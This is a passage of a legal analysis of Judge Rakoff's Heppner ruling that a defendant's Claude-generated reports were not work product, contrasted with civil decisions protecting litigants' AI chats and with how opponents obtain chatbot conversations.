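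Rakoff started from *Nobles*, under which the doctrine, at its core, shelters "the mental processes of the attorney". In the next few sentences, which he did not quote, the Court called the doctrine "an intensely practical one" and extended it to investigators and other agents because lawyers depend on them. That extension covers only people who work for a lawyer, so *Nobles* does not settle whether the doctrine protects a defendant who prepares alone. Such a defendant could, however, cite the Court's remark that justice requires thorough preparation of "each side of the case".

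### Documents that affect a strategy but do not reflect it

Rakoff built his test from two Second Circuit decisions. *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2003) supplied the rule that the work-product doctrine protects materials prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" in anticipation of litigation. *Matter of Grand Jury Subpoenas* (1992) supplied the test for papers in a client's possession, whose protection depends on a "real, rather than speculative, concern" that disclosure would expose the lawyer's thinking.

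Heppner failed both tests because O'Neil conceded that counsel had not asked for the documents and that they affected counsel's strategy without reflecting it. A client's note about a forgotten meeting affects strategy if it leads the lawyer to call a new witness, whereas a client's note recording the lawyer's plan to call that witness reflects strategy and would reveal the plan to a prosecutor who read it.

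The defence's second concession may have gone further than necessary. O'Neil also told Rakoff that the documents incorporated information from the firm. If Heppner had typed in his lawyers' opinion of which charge was weakest, that passage would have revealed their thinking, even if the rest of the report did not. The defence could have asked Rakoff to read the documents privately and protect any such passages, but nothing in his opinion suggests that it did. The claimants in the 2003 case made a similar omission, and the Second Circuit rejected their claim as too conclusory because they had neither identified any documents nor submitted any for the judge's private review.

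### The criminal discovery rule

At the hearing the defence cited Rule 16(b)(2)(A), which exempts a defendant's own reports from discovery by the government. Rakoff replied that agents had seized these reports under a warrant, and the rule's text supports him. The exemption provides that another part of Rule 16 "does not authorize discovery or inspection" of the listed papers, so it doesn't limit other ways of obtaining them, such as a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court read Rule 16 just as narrowly in *Nobles*, holding that it addresses "only pretrial discovery" and does not restrict a judge's power over evidence at trial.

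Rule 16 could still have helped Heppner as a guide to the scope of the general work-product doctrine. In *Nobles* the Court cited it, along with its civil counterpart, when explaining why protection extends beyond papers the lawyer writes. Then as now, the rule listed the defendant separately from the defendant's lawyer and agents. As Blasie notes, the criminal rule defines protected papers by type, such as reports and memoranda, whereas the civil rule refers to their content, such as legal theories. Rule 16 therefore exempts a defendant's report from discovery even if it reveals nothing about a lawyer's thinking. Rakoff found the rule inapplicable and did not discuss whether it still shows what the doctrine should cover.

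The judge did not hold that a search warrant defeats work-product protection. If the agents had found a strategy memorandum by Quinn Emanuel in Heppner's desk, it would have passed both of his tests. Justice White, concurring in *Nobles*, would have confined the doctrine largely to pretrial discovery, and on that view the warrant alone might have defeated Heppner's claim. But the majority in *Nobles* thought the reasons for the doctrine "do not disappear once trial has begun".

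### *Shih v. Petal Card*

The other case the defence cited, *Shih*, came closer to supporting its argument. The plaintiff in that civil suit wanted to withhold communications she had prepared for litigation and exchanged with a man who was her lawyer and later became her husband. The magistrate judge allowed this without requiring proof that the man was acting as her lawyer at the time or that another lawyer had directed the work.

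Rakoff rejected the main conclusion of *Shih*, that the doctrine also covers material that no attorney prepared or directed, though he could have distinguished it as a civil case, or as one in which the other person was at least a lawyer. He argued from the doctrine's purpose, quoting *Parneros v. Barnes & Noble*, a decision cited in *Shih*, on the need for "a zone of privacy in which a lawyer can prepare". Del Pizzo and Singh (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research*, sum up his view as being that the doctrine protects the thinking of "the attorney, not the client". Cleary Gottlieb likewise writes that the doctrine exists to protect attorneys' mental processes, and thinks that the Michigan ruling for a litigant without a lawyer did not change this understanding.

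The doctrine could protect more than lawyers' thinking, even if that is its main purpose. Clients also prepare for litigation, and a client who expects the other side to read a candid list of weaknesses in the case may not write one. The Supreme Court had the same concern about lawyers in *Hickman*. Rakoff needed a reason to treat the client's list differently, and the purpose he quoted does not give one because it describes only the lawyer's work.

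Rakoff rejected *Shih* on principle, and in doing so he also took a position on civil cases, which he did not need to do. Civil cases have a written rule on work product, which he did not cite.

### The words "by or for another party"

Congress and the courts put most of the doctrine into Civil Rule 26(b)(3) in 1970. The rule ordinarily bars discovery of documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative". It lists the party's attorney as one such representative, along with consultants, insurers and agents. A report that a party writes alone is prepared by a party. If the rule covered only work that a lawyer did or ordered, the words "by or for another party" would add almost nothing.

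According to the committee's note, the rulemakers chose this wording to settle a disagreement among courts over whether *Hickman* protected only lawyers' work. They wanted the new rule to apply "not merely as to materials prepared by an attorney" and to protect "each side's informal evaluation of its case", which fairly describes Heppner's reports. The rule would probably also cover what Claude wrote for him, since it applies to documents prepared for a party as well as by one.

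McGuireWoods reads the rule the same way, writing that it "on its face" lets non-lawyers create work product and that some courts seem to misunderstand this. A lawyer's involvement can still be evidence that someone made a document because of expected litigation and not for ordinary business, as McGuireWoods explains in discussing a January 2026 dispute over an insurer's claim notes. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had written the reports in anticipation of litigation, so Heppner did not need such evidence.

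Rakoff's emphasis on lawyers has more support in the next paragraph of the rule. When a court orders disclosure because an opponent has shown substantial need, it must still protect the mental impressions and legal theories of "a party's attorney or other representative". The paragraph does not mention the party's own theories. A civil litigant's private analysis may therefore get only the ordinary, weaker protection, although the committee also assumed in its note that a party may keep internal documents of this kind confidential. In either case, the rule gives lawyers' thinking extra protection within a larger class of protected material, whereas Rakoff made that thinking a condition for any protection.

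### Whether a criminal case is different

The Civil Rules did not govern Heppner's prosecution, and Rule 16 did not cover papers seized under a warrant. Rakoff therefore had to apply the judge-made doctrine that began with *Hickman*. Blasie argues that there are two work-product doctrines, one in the rules and one in the case law, and that the judge-made version fills gaps but gives way wherever a rule conflicts with it. On that theory, Rakoff could make the judge-made doctrine narrower than Rule 26(b)(3) because no conflicting rule applied. This is probably the best defence of his silence about the civil rule, but it does not explain why he rejected *Shih*, a civil case in which the rule did apply.

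The difference between civil and criminal cases also provides an argument for the judge's result, though he did not make it. Work-product protection covers a document but not the facts in it, so a civil opponent who cannot read a party's notes can still question the party under oath about what happened. Prosecutors cannot question a defendant who invokes the Fifth Amendment. The defendant's writings may be their only account from the defendant, so protecting those writings would keep more evidence out of criminal trials than out of civil ones.

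*Nobles* and Rule 16 both weigh against that argument, though it is a respectable reason for caution. In *Nobles*, the Supreme Court thought the doctrine more important in criminal cases, where a person's liberty is at stake. Rule 16 already keeps some evidence from prosecutors by exempting a defendant's own reports from discovery. A court that relied on the argument would need to explain why the same reports deserve no protection once agents find them.

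Rakoff could also have treated the reports as work product without necessarily losing them as evidence. The protection is qualified, so the government could still have obtained them by showing a substantial need. That might have been difficult, at least before trial, because prosecutors had agreed not to read the documents. Under his narrower definition of work product, they didn't have to show that need.

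### What the Second Circuit had decided

Rakoff wrote that the Second Circuit has "repeatedly stressed" that the work-product doctrine protects lawyers' mental processes. The passages he quoted support this, but the documents in the two main cases he relied on were very different from Heppner's.

In the 2003 case, a grand jury sought Swiss bank records from the Mercator Corporation, its chairman James Giffen and their law firm, Akin Gump, according to Casemine's *Work Product Doctrine Limited in Grand Jury Investigations*. In the 1992 case, prosecutors sought a company's records held by the law firm Paul Weiss. The trial judge found that those records were not attorney-client communications, the product of an attorney, or the client's own expressions. The AI Documents, by contrast, contained a defendant's analysis of the case against him.

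Business and bank records do not become work product just because a law firm has them in its files. Rule 26(b)(3) would not protect them either, since people don't create ordinary records in anticipation of litigation. The Second Circuit could therefore have reached the same results without deciding whether a client's own defence analysis qualifies. Its language was also less absolute than Rakoff's conclusion, because in the passages he quoted, the court wrote that the doctrine "generally" does not shield documents prepared by people other than attorneys and their agents.

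*Bice v. Robb* (2013), which Rakoff cited last, is closer. The Second Circuit declined to protect documents in that case because they were not the work of someone acting as the plaintiff's attorney. But it did so in a summary order, which is not binding precedent. The magistrate judge in *Shih* sat in the same district as Rakoff, under the same appeals court, and still protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff's reading of the Second Circuit's language is reasonable, but the decisions he cited did not require it.

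### The same reports in handwriting

Suppose Heppner had written the same facts and possible defences on a legal pad instead of using a chatbot, and had given his lawyers a copy. Suppose agents then found the pad during their search.

Under Rakoff's reasoning, the pad is not work product, because no lawyer wrote it or asked for it and, if counsel made the same concessions, it doesn't reflect their strategy. His discussion of work product does not depend on Anthropic's privacy policy, on training, or on whether Claude is a tool or a third party, so the result would be the same if that part of the opinion were about a pen instead of Claude.

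The privilege claim might have a different outcome, because the pad would resemble the notes for counsel in *DeFonte* and Heppner would not have shared its contents with Claude first. The table shows how Rakoff's reasoning would apply to a report that a client writes for a lawyer when charges are expected.

| How the client makes the report | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
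| By hand, unprompted | Good claim under *DeFonte* | No |
| With Claude, unprompted | No | No |
| By hand, at the lawyer's request | Good claim | Yes |
| With Claude, at the lawyer's request | Arguable, if the exchange is confidential | Yes, unless using Claude waived it |

For work product, only a request from the lawyer would change the result, so the usual advice to buy an enterprise account does little on this point for a client in Heppner's position. National Law Review's *Same Week, Different Frameworks* (2026) says the ruling depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of attorney direction, and that changing either fact changes the analysis. That is fair for privilege, but better privacy terms would not have made Heppner's reports work product, because his lawyers still would not have asked for them.

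The rule also affects clients who have never used a chatbot. If a defendant lists the weak points in the prosecution's case on paper only to think them through, and never means the list for a lawyer, it is not privileged, and under Rakoff's reading it is not work product either. Writing the list for the lawyer and taking it to their next meeting would be safer, and safer still if the lawyer had asked for it first.

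## Courts that protected AI conversations as work product

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Detroit refused to make a plaintiff hand over records of her use of ChatGPT. (Magistrate judges handle pretrial disputes for a court's district judges.) By the end of October, judges in at least five other cases had accepted that a litigant's AI conversations can be work product even if no lawyer asked the litigant to use AI.

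In 2024, a federal judge in California held in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that lawyers' ChatGPT prompts were opinion work product. The lawyers had written them while testing ChatGPT before suing OpenAI for copyright infringement on behalf of authors. Rakoff could have reached the same result under his own test, because the prompts came from lawyers and showed their thinking. The 2026 cases are harder because the litigants wrote the prompts themselves.

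### *Warner v. Gilbarco*

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination, and represented herself after her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco's lawyer then questioned her at length about AI in her deposition, and in December 2025 the company asked the court to compel her to produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan denied Gilbarco's motion to compel production of records of AI conversations. Gilbarco had filed the motion 18 days after discovery closed and had not shown good cause for the delay. He found that the records were irrelevant, or at best too marginal to justify the effort of producing them. He also found that Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which covers material that a party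 prepares for litigation, protected them from discovery.

Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived any protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material "to an adversary or in a way likely to get in an adversary's hand". ChatGPT and similar software "are tools, not persons", he wrote, even if they might have administrators in the background. Gilbarco had cited no case, only a Law360 article containing rhetorical questions. Patti told the company that its "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate", and he agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would end work-product protection for material written in almost every modern drafting program.

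In the same order, Patti refused Warner's demand for two internal investigation reports written by the company's compliance staff. He read them privately and found that the staff had prepared them in anticipation of litigation. He concluded that each side was trying to obtain the other's thinking while shielding its own, and that he would "order production of neither". This is a good practical argument for his reading of the rule. Gilbarco had professionals to write its analysis, while Warner used ChatGPT, so if only lawyers' analysis counted as work product, the company could have kept its reports private and read her analysis.

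The waiver ruling in *Warner* is weaker than its many citations suggest. Patti could have denied the motion for lateness alone, and he began his discussion of waiver with "Even if this information were discoverable". His remark about tools is a single sentence, and he cited no authority for it. The remark became influential because later judges adopted it after fuller argument.

### How a party loses each protection

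Patti took his waiver test from older appeals cases. In one, a 1980 dispute between the government and AT&T, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals wrote that voluntary disclosure to a third person generally waives attorney-client privilege but "should not suffice in itself for waiver of the work product privilege".

The tests differ because the protections have different purposes. Privilege lets a client speak to a lawyer in confidence, and a client who tells an outsider the same things gives up that confidence. Work product protection stops an opponent from taking a party's preparation, and showing that preparation to someone with no stake in the case does not help the opponent.

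A landlord being sued by a tenant might write out the weak points in his own case and show them to his sister. If he wrote them in a letter to his lawyer, he may lose attorney-client privilege. If he claims the document as work product, showing it to her doesn't waive that protection unless she is likely to pass it to the tenant.

The landlord would keep work-product protection if he gave the page to ChatGPT instead of his sister. If ChatGPT is only a tool, he has shown the page to nobody. If using it amounts to telling OpenAI, he has shown the page to a company that is not his adversary and has no evident reason to send it to his tenant. Patti's phrase shortens the argument, but a court can reach his result without it. The phrase could decide a privilege dispute, however, because disclosure to almost any outsider can be enough to waive privilege. A judge could thus agree with everything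 Rakoff wrote about Claude and Anthropic as third parties and still protect the conversation as work product.

The phrase would matter more if the provider were the opponent, as when someone sues OpenAI and uses ChatGPT to prepare the case. The lawyers in *Tremblay* did that, and the judge still treated their prompts as work product.

In criminal cases the adversary is the government, and the large providers' consumer terms allow some disclosure to authorities. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a defendant who types a defence into a chatbot has made the prosecution more likely to obtain it. That argument would have been weak in *Heppner*, because agents found the AI Documents in Heppner's home and did not get them from Anthropic.

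### *Morgan v. V2X*

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave the fullest reasoning for protecting AI conversations in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, accused V2X of race discrimination and retaliation. V2X suspected that he had given its confidential documents to an AI service. It sought the name of the service and a stricter protective order, but not his conversations. Morgan argued that his choice of software was itself work product.

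Braswell held that the doctrine covered a pro se litigant's use of AI, though she still ordered him to name the tool. Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party prepares, and she found "no support in the rule's text" for requiring a lawyer's involvement. Judges had already applied the rule to the diaries, agendas and notebooks of people without lawyers. She quoted a judge on Rakoff's court who wrote in 1988 that a pro se plaintiff "is entitled to no less protection" than one with an attorney. She also thought that requiring counsel would further disadvantage unrepresented people just as AI was making it feasible for them to advocate for themselves.

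Braswell was more careful than Patti about how strong the protection is. Patti had approvingly quoted Warner's appeal to the "heightened protection afforded to opinion work product", but Braswell pointed out that a party's own theories get only ordinary work-product protection, which an opponent can overcome by showing substantial need.

On waiver, Braswell accepted that using AI technically discloses information to a third party, but wrote that an adversary was highly unlikely to receive it "absent some legal process to compel it". She was right to disregard legal process, even though that is how opponents normally get each other's documents. If the mere possibility of a court order waived the protection, no work product would survive an opponent's request.

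Braswell also disagreed with Rakoff about confidentiality. She thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using a chatbot, even knowing that a company collects and stores the text. She relied on the *Warshak* email case and on *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2018 that people do not automatically lose their privacy in information that a company holds. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to simulate empathy, build trust and encourage people to talk.

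The reasoning about privacy is the least convincing part of the opinion. Braswell cited research that people tell chatbots sensitive things without appreciating what happens to the information afterwards. That explains why users expect privacy, but a mistaken expectation is not necessarily reasonable. Her work-product ruling does not depend on this reasoning, because under the adversary test Morgan could have kept his protection even if he had no expectation of privacy from the provider.

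*Morgan* also has a weakness as precedent. V2X had asked only for the tool's name, so Braswell did not have to rule on a demand for the conversations.

According to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, the court in *Tym v. Cerno* adopted her reasoning "at this time and for this case only", and held that the work product doctrine would protect the plaintiff's exchanges "if" he had used generative AI to prepare his filings. The court had apparently not found that he used AI, so *Tym* adds little support to this line of cases.

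### An executive with lawyers of his own

*Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* is the closest match to *Heppner* on the facts. The case arose from a car dealership buyout (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*). Kris Tate, an executive of the plaintiff company, had used ChatGPT to think through the dispute without direction from the company's lawyers. The defendants moved to compel production of the conversations, arguing that a non-lawyer's chats are not work product and that Tate had in any case waived the protection by using ChatGPT.

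Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and ruled on 3 June 2026 that the company could withhold most of them. He applied Texas Rule 192.5(a)(1), which protects work done "by or for a party" because of expected litigation, including mental impressions. He found that the rule's words "plainly appear" to extend protection to non-lawyers, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court*. He followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver. He ordered the company to produce some pages that did not qualify and to identify the discovery material Tate had given ChatGPT.

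Tate, like Heppner, had acted without direction from his lawyers, so Dorfman could not distinguish *Heppner* on that ground. He openly disagreed with that ruling. *Tate* is therefore more useful than *Warner* or *Morgan* to a client who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot without being told to.

Commentators disagree about whether a federal court could reach the same result. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the result entirely to the word "party" in the Texas rule, calls that language "an outlier", and warns that the same facts in federal court would look like *Heppner*. Haynes Boone likewise contrasts the Texas rule with a federal standard that requires a lawyer's direction. But Schwegmann and Barnes's *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (2026) points out that the federal civil rule also protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and concludes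 that courts are reading similar words differently.

Schwegmann and Barnes are right, because the requirement that a lawyer direct the work comes from Rakoff's test in a criminal case, not from the federal civil rule. Unlike the main federal provision, the Texas rule mentions a party's mental impressions. But a saved conversation is also material that a party prepared, so Tate's chats would fit either rule.

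The decision's form is a better reason for caution. Dorfman ruled in a minute entry, under a local procedure that lets parties raise discovery disputes by letter. Schwegmann and Barnes explain that such an entry is not final and either side could still file a formal motion and ask him to reconsider. No other judge has to follow it. Dorfman himself called the issue novel and noted that every authority the parties cited dated from 2026.

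### A subpoena to OpenAI

The next day, a judge of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, Long Island, considered a more aggressive demand in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a dispute among members of a lending company. (Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a trial court.) One defendant, John Recchio, represented himself. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything he had typed, uploaded or received while drafting his court papers and his messages to them, and for every exchange that mentioned them, the company, or the claims and defences in the case.

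The plaintiffs relied on *Heppner*. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Recchio compared his use of ChatGPT to "scribbling notes on a legal pad or brainstorming strategy with a colleague". Those comparisons would conflict in a privilege dispute, because a colleague is a third party and a legal pad is not, but the difference does no harm under the adversary test.

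Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena. She quoted Braswell at length, noted that *Heppner* was a criminal case, and found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. She also warned Recchio that his own use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the state's new rules on AI use.

Fischer's decision gives broad protection with little explanation. New York has its own statute on trial preparation, and she quoted the requirement that a party must have prepared the material "solely in anticipation of litigation". The party resisting disclosure has to prove this, but she did not explain how Recchio had done so. The second half of the subpoena could easily have covered conversations with another purpose, such as running the business, which would seem to fail that test. A narrower subpoena, limited to exchanges about a particular transaction before the lawsuit,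 might have better prospects. Fischer left room for one by excusing OpenAI from producing records "unless a further court order should issue".

Large companies have made similar claims. In the copyright suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against the image-generating company Midjourney, a California magistrate judge ordered the studios in June to produce some data on their use of AI. According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, the judge found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or barred by work-product protection. The studios have lawyers, so this protection did not depend on a party representing itself. But the ruling is weak evidence on Heppner's situation, because the studios' lawyers may have written or ordered the material the judge protected.

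### Proof for each document

In October a Florida magistrate judge accepted the main legal argument for protecting AI chats as work product but still ordered some disclosed. The Fontainebleau, a Miami Beach hotel, is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation. It asked for his AI chats about the hotel and its staff, and he tried to withhold all his communications with AI platforms as work product. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the judge granted access to some of them because they could show whether Boteach had meant to harm the company, which bears on punitive damages.

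Rule 26(b)(3) can cover what a party prepares on an outside AI platform, even without a lawyer's direction, according to the ruling's main passages as quoted in the law firm Crowell's tracker of AI privilege rulings (2026). But the party has to claim the protection for specific documents and support the claim with "evidence establishing that the materials were prepared in anticipation of litigation". The judge wrote that using AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection", so a court has to examine the purpose and circumstances of particular communications.

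A hypothetical defamation dispute shows why the purpose of a conversation matters. If someone angry with a hotel asks a chatbot to make a post about it more cutting, the conversation is part of writing the post and is not work product, even if a lawsuit follows. If the hotel's lawyers then threaten to sue and the same person asks which sentences might be defamatory, that conversation is preparation for litigation. A request for help writing a second post that the hotel could not sue over would serve both purposes, and a judge would have to decide which one explains the conversation.

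One long session could contain all of these requests, and it is unclear whether that session would count as one document or several. Dorfman handled a similar problem in Texas by ordering certain pages produced. A party who wants to withhold part of a session would need to mark that part and show when litigation became likely, such as with a dated letter from the other side's lawyers. This is manageable for about 31 documents but would be difficult for a pro se litigant who has used a chatbot every day for a year.

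Recchio might have done worse under the Florida approach, since Fischer protected his whole account without sorting its contents. Heppner would probably have done better, because he could have pointed to a grand jury subpoena and his status as the target of an investigation. Rakoff was also willing to assume that Heppner wrote the reports in anticipation of litigation.

*Fontainebleau* is a stronger authority against Rakoff's work-product ruling than *Assini*, even though the Florida judge ordered disclosure and the New York judge did not, because it is a federal decision that applies the federal rule and treats a lawyer's direction as unnecessary. The decision also weakens Minerva26's June warning that the wording of the Texas rule was what saved Tate.

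### Why the courts disagree with *Heppner*

Each contrary decision differs from *Heppner* in at least one way that might explain the result even if the courts agree about the law. Heppner was a criminal defendant in federal court, and he had lawyers.

| Case | Civil case | User had no lawyer | State rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Morgan* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Tate* | Yes | No | Yes |
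| *Assini* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Fontainebleau* | Yes | Unclear | No |

All of them are civil cases, and Braswell gave that as her first reason for distinguishing *Heppner*, because Rule 26(b)(3) governed her case and not Rakoff's. Steptoe doubts that this reconciles the rulings, because courts apply the work-product doctrine in much the same way in civil and criminal cases. The best answer comes from the three lawyers who defended Rakoff's ruling for the NDNY-FCBA. They point out that the Second Circuit's formula for criminal cases, material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", has stood since 2003, and that a district judge in New York would have found it difficult to depart from it. Judges in Michigan, Colorado, Texas and Florida had no such formula to follow, so on this view the split is partly regional.

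The formula may not have bound Rakoff so tightly, however. The Second Circuit described the doctrine in the same sentence as "now codified in Rule 16(b)(2)" of the criminal rules. That rule exempts reports by the defendant as well as by the defendant's lawyer. If the rule codifies the doctrine, "by or at the behest of counsel" is an incomplete summary. Civil judges within the Second Circuit have also protected litigants' own notes. Besides the 1988 decision, Braswell cited a 2012 ruling from the Eastern District of New York on a pro se litigant's notes about a deposition.

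Baker Donelson thinks the critical difference is whether the user is both party and advocate. This fits *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*, and Rakoff could accept it without contradicting his opinion in *Heppner*. He thought the doctrine exists to give a lawyer room to prepare, and a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's job. So a defendant who represented himself before Rakoff would have a good argument for protecting his AI conversations.

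Lee and colleagues go further, describing the tension as more about differing circumstances than a genuine split. They report that all four civil decisions they discuss distinguish *Heppner* by the gap between client and counsel, but only *Morgan* clearly does. Patti ruled before Rakoff had written his opinion and did not mention the case. Fischer referred to the difference between criminal and civil matters. Dorfman's case involved the same gap as *Heppner*, and he disagreed with Rakoff outright.

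The pro se explanation also does not fully fit *Warner*. Warner had lawyers for part of her case, and Gilbarco asked about her use of AI throughout the lawsuit. If protection depended on having no lawyer, Patti would have needed to separate what she typed before her lawyers withdrew from what she typed afterwards. He did not do so, and Rule 26(b)(3) did not require it, because she was a party the whole time.

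State law does little to explain why these courts protected AI conversations. The Texas rule and the federal civil rule use nearly the same words, and New York's requirement that litigation be the sole purpose, if anything, makes protection harder to obtain.

Waiver does not explain the disagreement either. As Schwegmann and Barnes note, Rakoff never decided whether using AI waives work-product protection, although the law firm Foley contrasts *Heppner* with *Warner* and *Morgan* on that point.

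The remaining disagreement is over whether the doctrine protects a client's own preparation when the client has a lawyer. Rakoff thought it generally does not, and he rejected the civil decision in *Shih* for that reason. Dorfman thought it does, and the Florida judge read the federal rule the same way. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's refusal of work-product protection surprising. Dorfman and the Florida judge have the better argument for civil cases, since the rule explicitly protects parties. The question is closer for criminal cases, and none of the decisions in the table involves a represented defendant whose own papers were seized by agents.

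No higher court has settled the question. Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions on AI and discovery in roughly four months of 2026, all by trial judges or magistrate judges, and found no appellate review by then. Crowell's tracker, which runs to the *Fontainebleau* ruling, also lists only trial-court decisions. Neither survey names a court that has followed Rakoff on work product. This is some sign of where civil judges are heading, but the sample is small, and the later judges relied heavily on *Warner* and *Morgan*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be. Rulings since then have dealt with other questions. On 2 December, for example, a Kansas magistrate judge decided that a pro se defendant had broken a protective order by giving an AI agent access to confidential files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder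 access was submission*).

### Work product without privilege

None of these judges held that attorney-client privilege covers a conversation with a chatbot. Gilbarco had asked Patti to overrule both Warner's privilege objection and her work-product objection. Patti relied on work product, and McGuireWoods reports that he did not address the privilege claim. One of the cases he cited on waiver states the usual rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party ends the privilege. Dorfman did not discuss attorney-client privilege either. Fischer referred to a "conditional privilege", but that is New York's name for the protection of trial preparation.

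Litigants who directly claimed attorney-client privilege for a chatbot have failed. Baker Donelson describes *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, in which a pro se plaintiff kept ChatGPT open during her deposition. When asked whether she was entering the questions into it, she invoked attorney-client privilege. The court told her that the privilege requires an attorney, and barred the practice.

For many users, work-product protection is a poor substitute for attorney-client privilege because it starts only when someone expects litigation. A shop owner who does not expect a lawsuit creates no work product when she asks a chatbot whether her lease allows a rent increase. The same exchange with a lawyer would have been privileged. If her landlord later sues her and she asks the chatbot how to answer the complaint, she can cite *Warner* and *Morgan* to withhold that conversation, but not the earlier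 one.

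## How AI conversations reach opponents, and what remains open to them

A dispute over work product begins only when an opponent knows that a conversation exists and wants to read it. Opponents get AI conversations mainly by seizing a device that holds a copy, demanding the conversation from the user in discovery, or seeking it from the company that runs the chatbot.

Agents took Heppner's reports from his home under a warrant. Police often find chats on a suspect's own device and do not need to get them from the AI company, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

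In civil cases, opponents ask for chats in discovery. TechSpot describes a teenager, named in court records only as R.K.C., who sued four social media companies in 2023 over addiction and harm to his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In an October 2024 conversation, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Three of the companies later settled and he dropped his claim against the fourth; one of his lawyers said the messages made no difference to that. R.K.C. typed the question while his lawsuit was under way, but he was trying to understand his father's remark, not preparing his case, so the decisions that protect litigants' AI conversations as work product would probably not have covered it.

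A Washington Post review, which TechSpot summarises, found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

### What a provider may disclose, and to whom

The main legal limit on getting conversations from the provider is the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute of 1986. It bars companies that offer the public electronic messaging, or remote storage and processing, from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosure with the customer's consent, or to the authorities if the company believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Prosecutors can also compel disclosure, though since the *Warshak* decision on email the large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for contents.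 The Act gives less protection to account details such as a subscriber's name, which prosecutors can get with a subpoena and companies may give to private parties.

A user may not learn of a warrant served on the provider until prosecutors file charges. They could therefore read a privileged conversation before anyone can object. Heppner, by contrast, knew that agents had taken his devices.

The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, and courts have concluded that a private litigant cannot use one to get the contents of someone's email from the provider. The litigant has to request the messages from the user, and a judge can order the user to download them. In *Assini*, Justice Fischer quashed the subpoena to OpenAI because it sought trial preparation materials. A user in Recchio's position could also object under the Act.

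Courts have not settled how far the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with email in mind, along with services that processed data for businesses on remote computers. A chatbot fits the second category fairly well, since the user sends text to a remote computer for processing. However, the Act protects the contents held by a processing service only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. A provider that may train its models on a conversation arguably has that authority. On that reading, an enterprise account whose contract bars training would be protected from civil subpoenas, while a consumer account with training switched on might not be. The training setting could therefore matter a good deal under the Act, even though it does little to distinguish a user from Heppner on confidentiality.

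Governments still obtain few conversations directly from OpenAI. TechSpot reports that the company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same months of 2024. These figures exclude conversations that police find on phones and laptops.

OpenAI also reports some users to the police on its own initiative. Its software flags conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, staff can review them, and the company may contact the authorities if the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In Florida, it told the FBI about a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it makes such reports.

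### Twenty million conversations in the copyright litigation

Civil plaintiffs in the New York copyright litigation have won access to far more conversations than that, because OpenAI is itself a defendant and its logs are evidence about its product. News organisations, including the New York Times, and a proposed class of authors accuse the company of training its models on their work without permission. They wanted records of what ordinary people typed into ChatGPT and the answers they received.

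The plaintiffs first needed OpenAI to keep the logs. OpenAI tried to narrow the May 2025 order requiring this, but Judge Sidney Stein refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The dispute in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* was over a sample of 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company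 to produce all 20 million. She thought a protective order and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs would protect users well enough. OpenAI had by then spent two and a half months removing information that identifies a person. She also pointed to a California copyright case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records.

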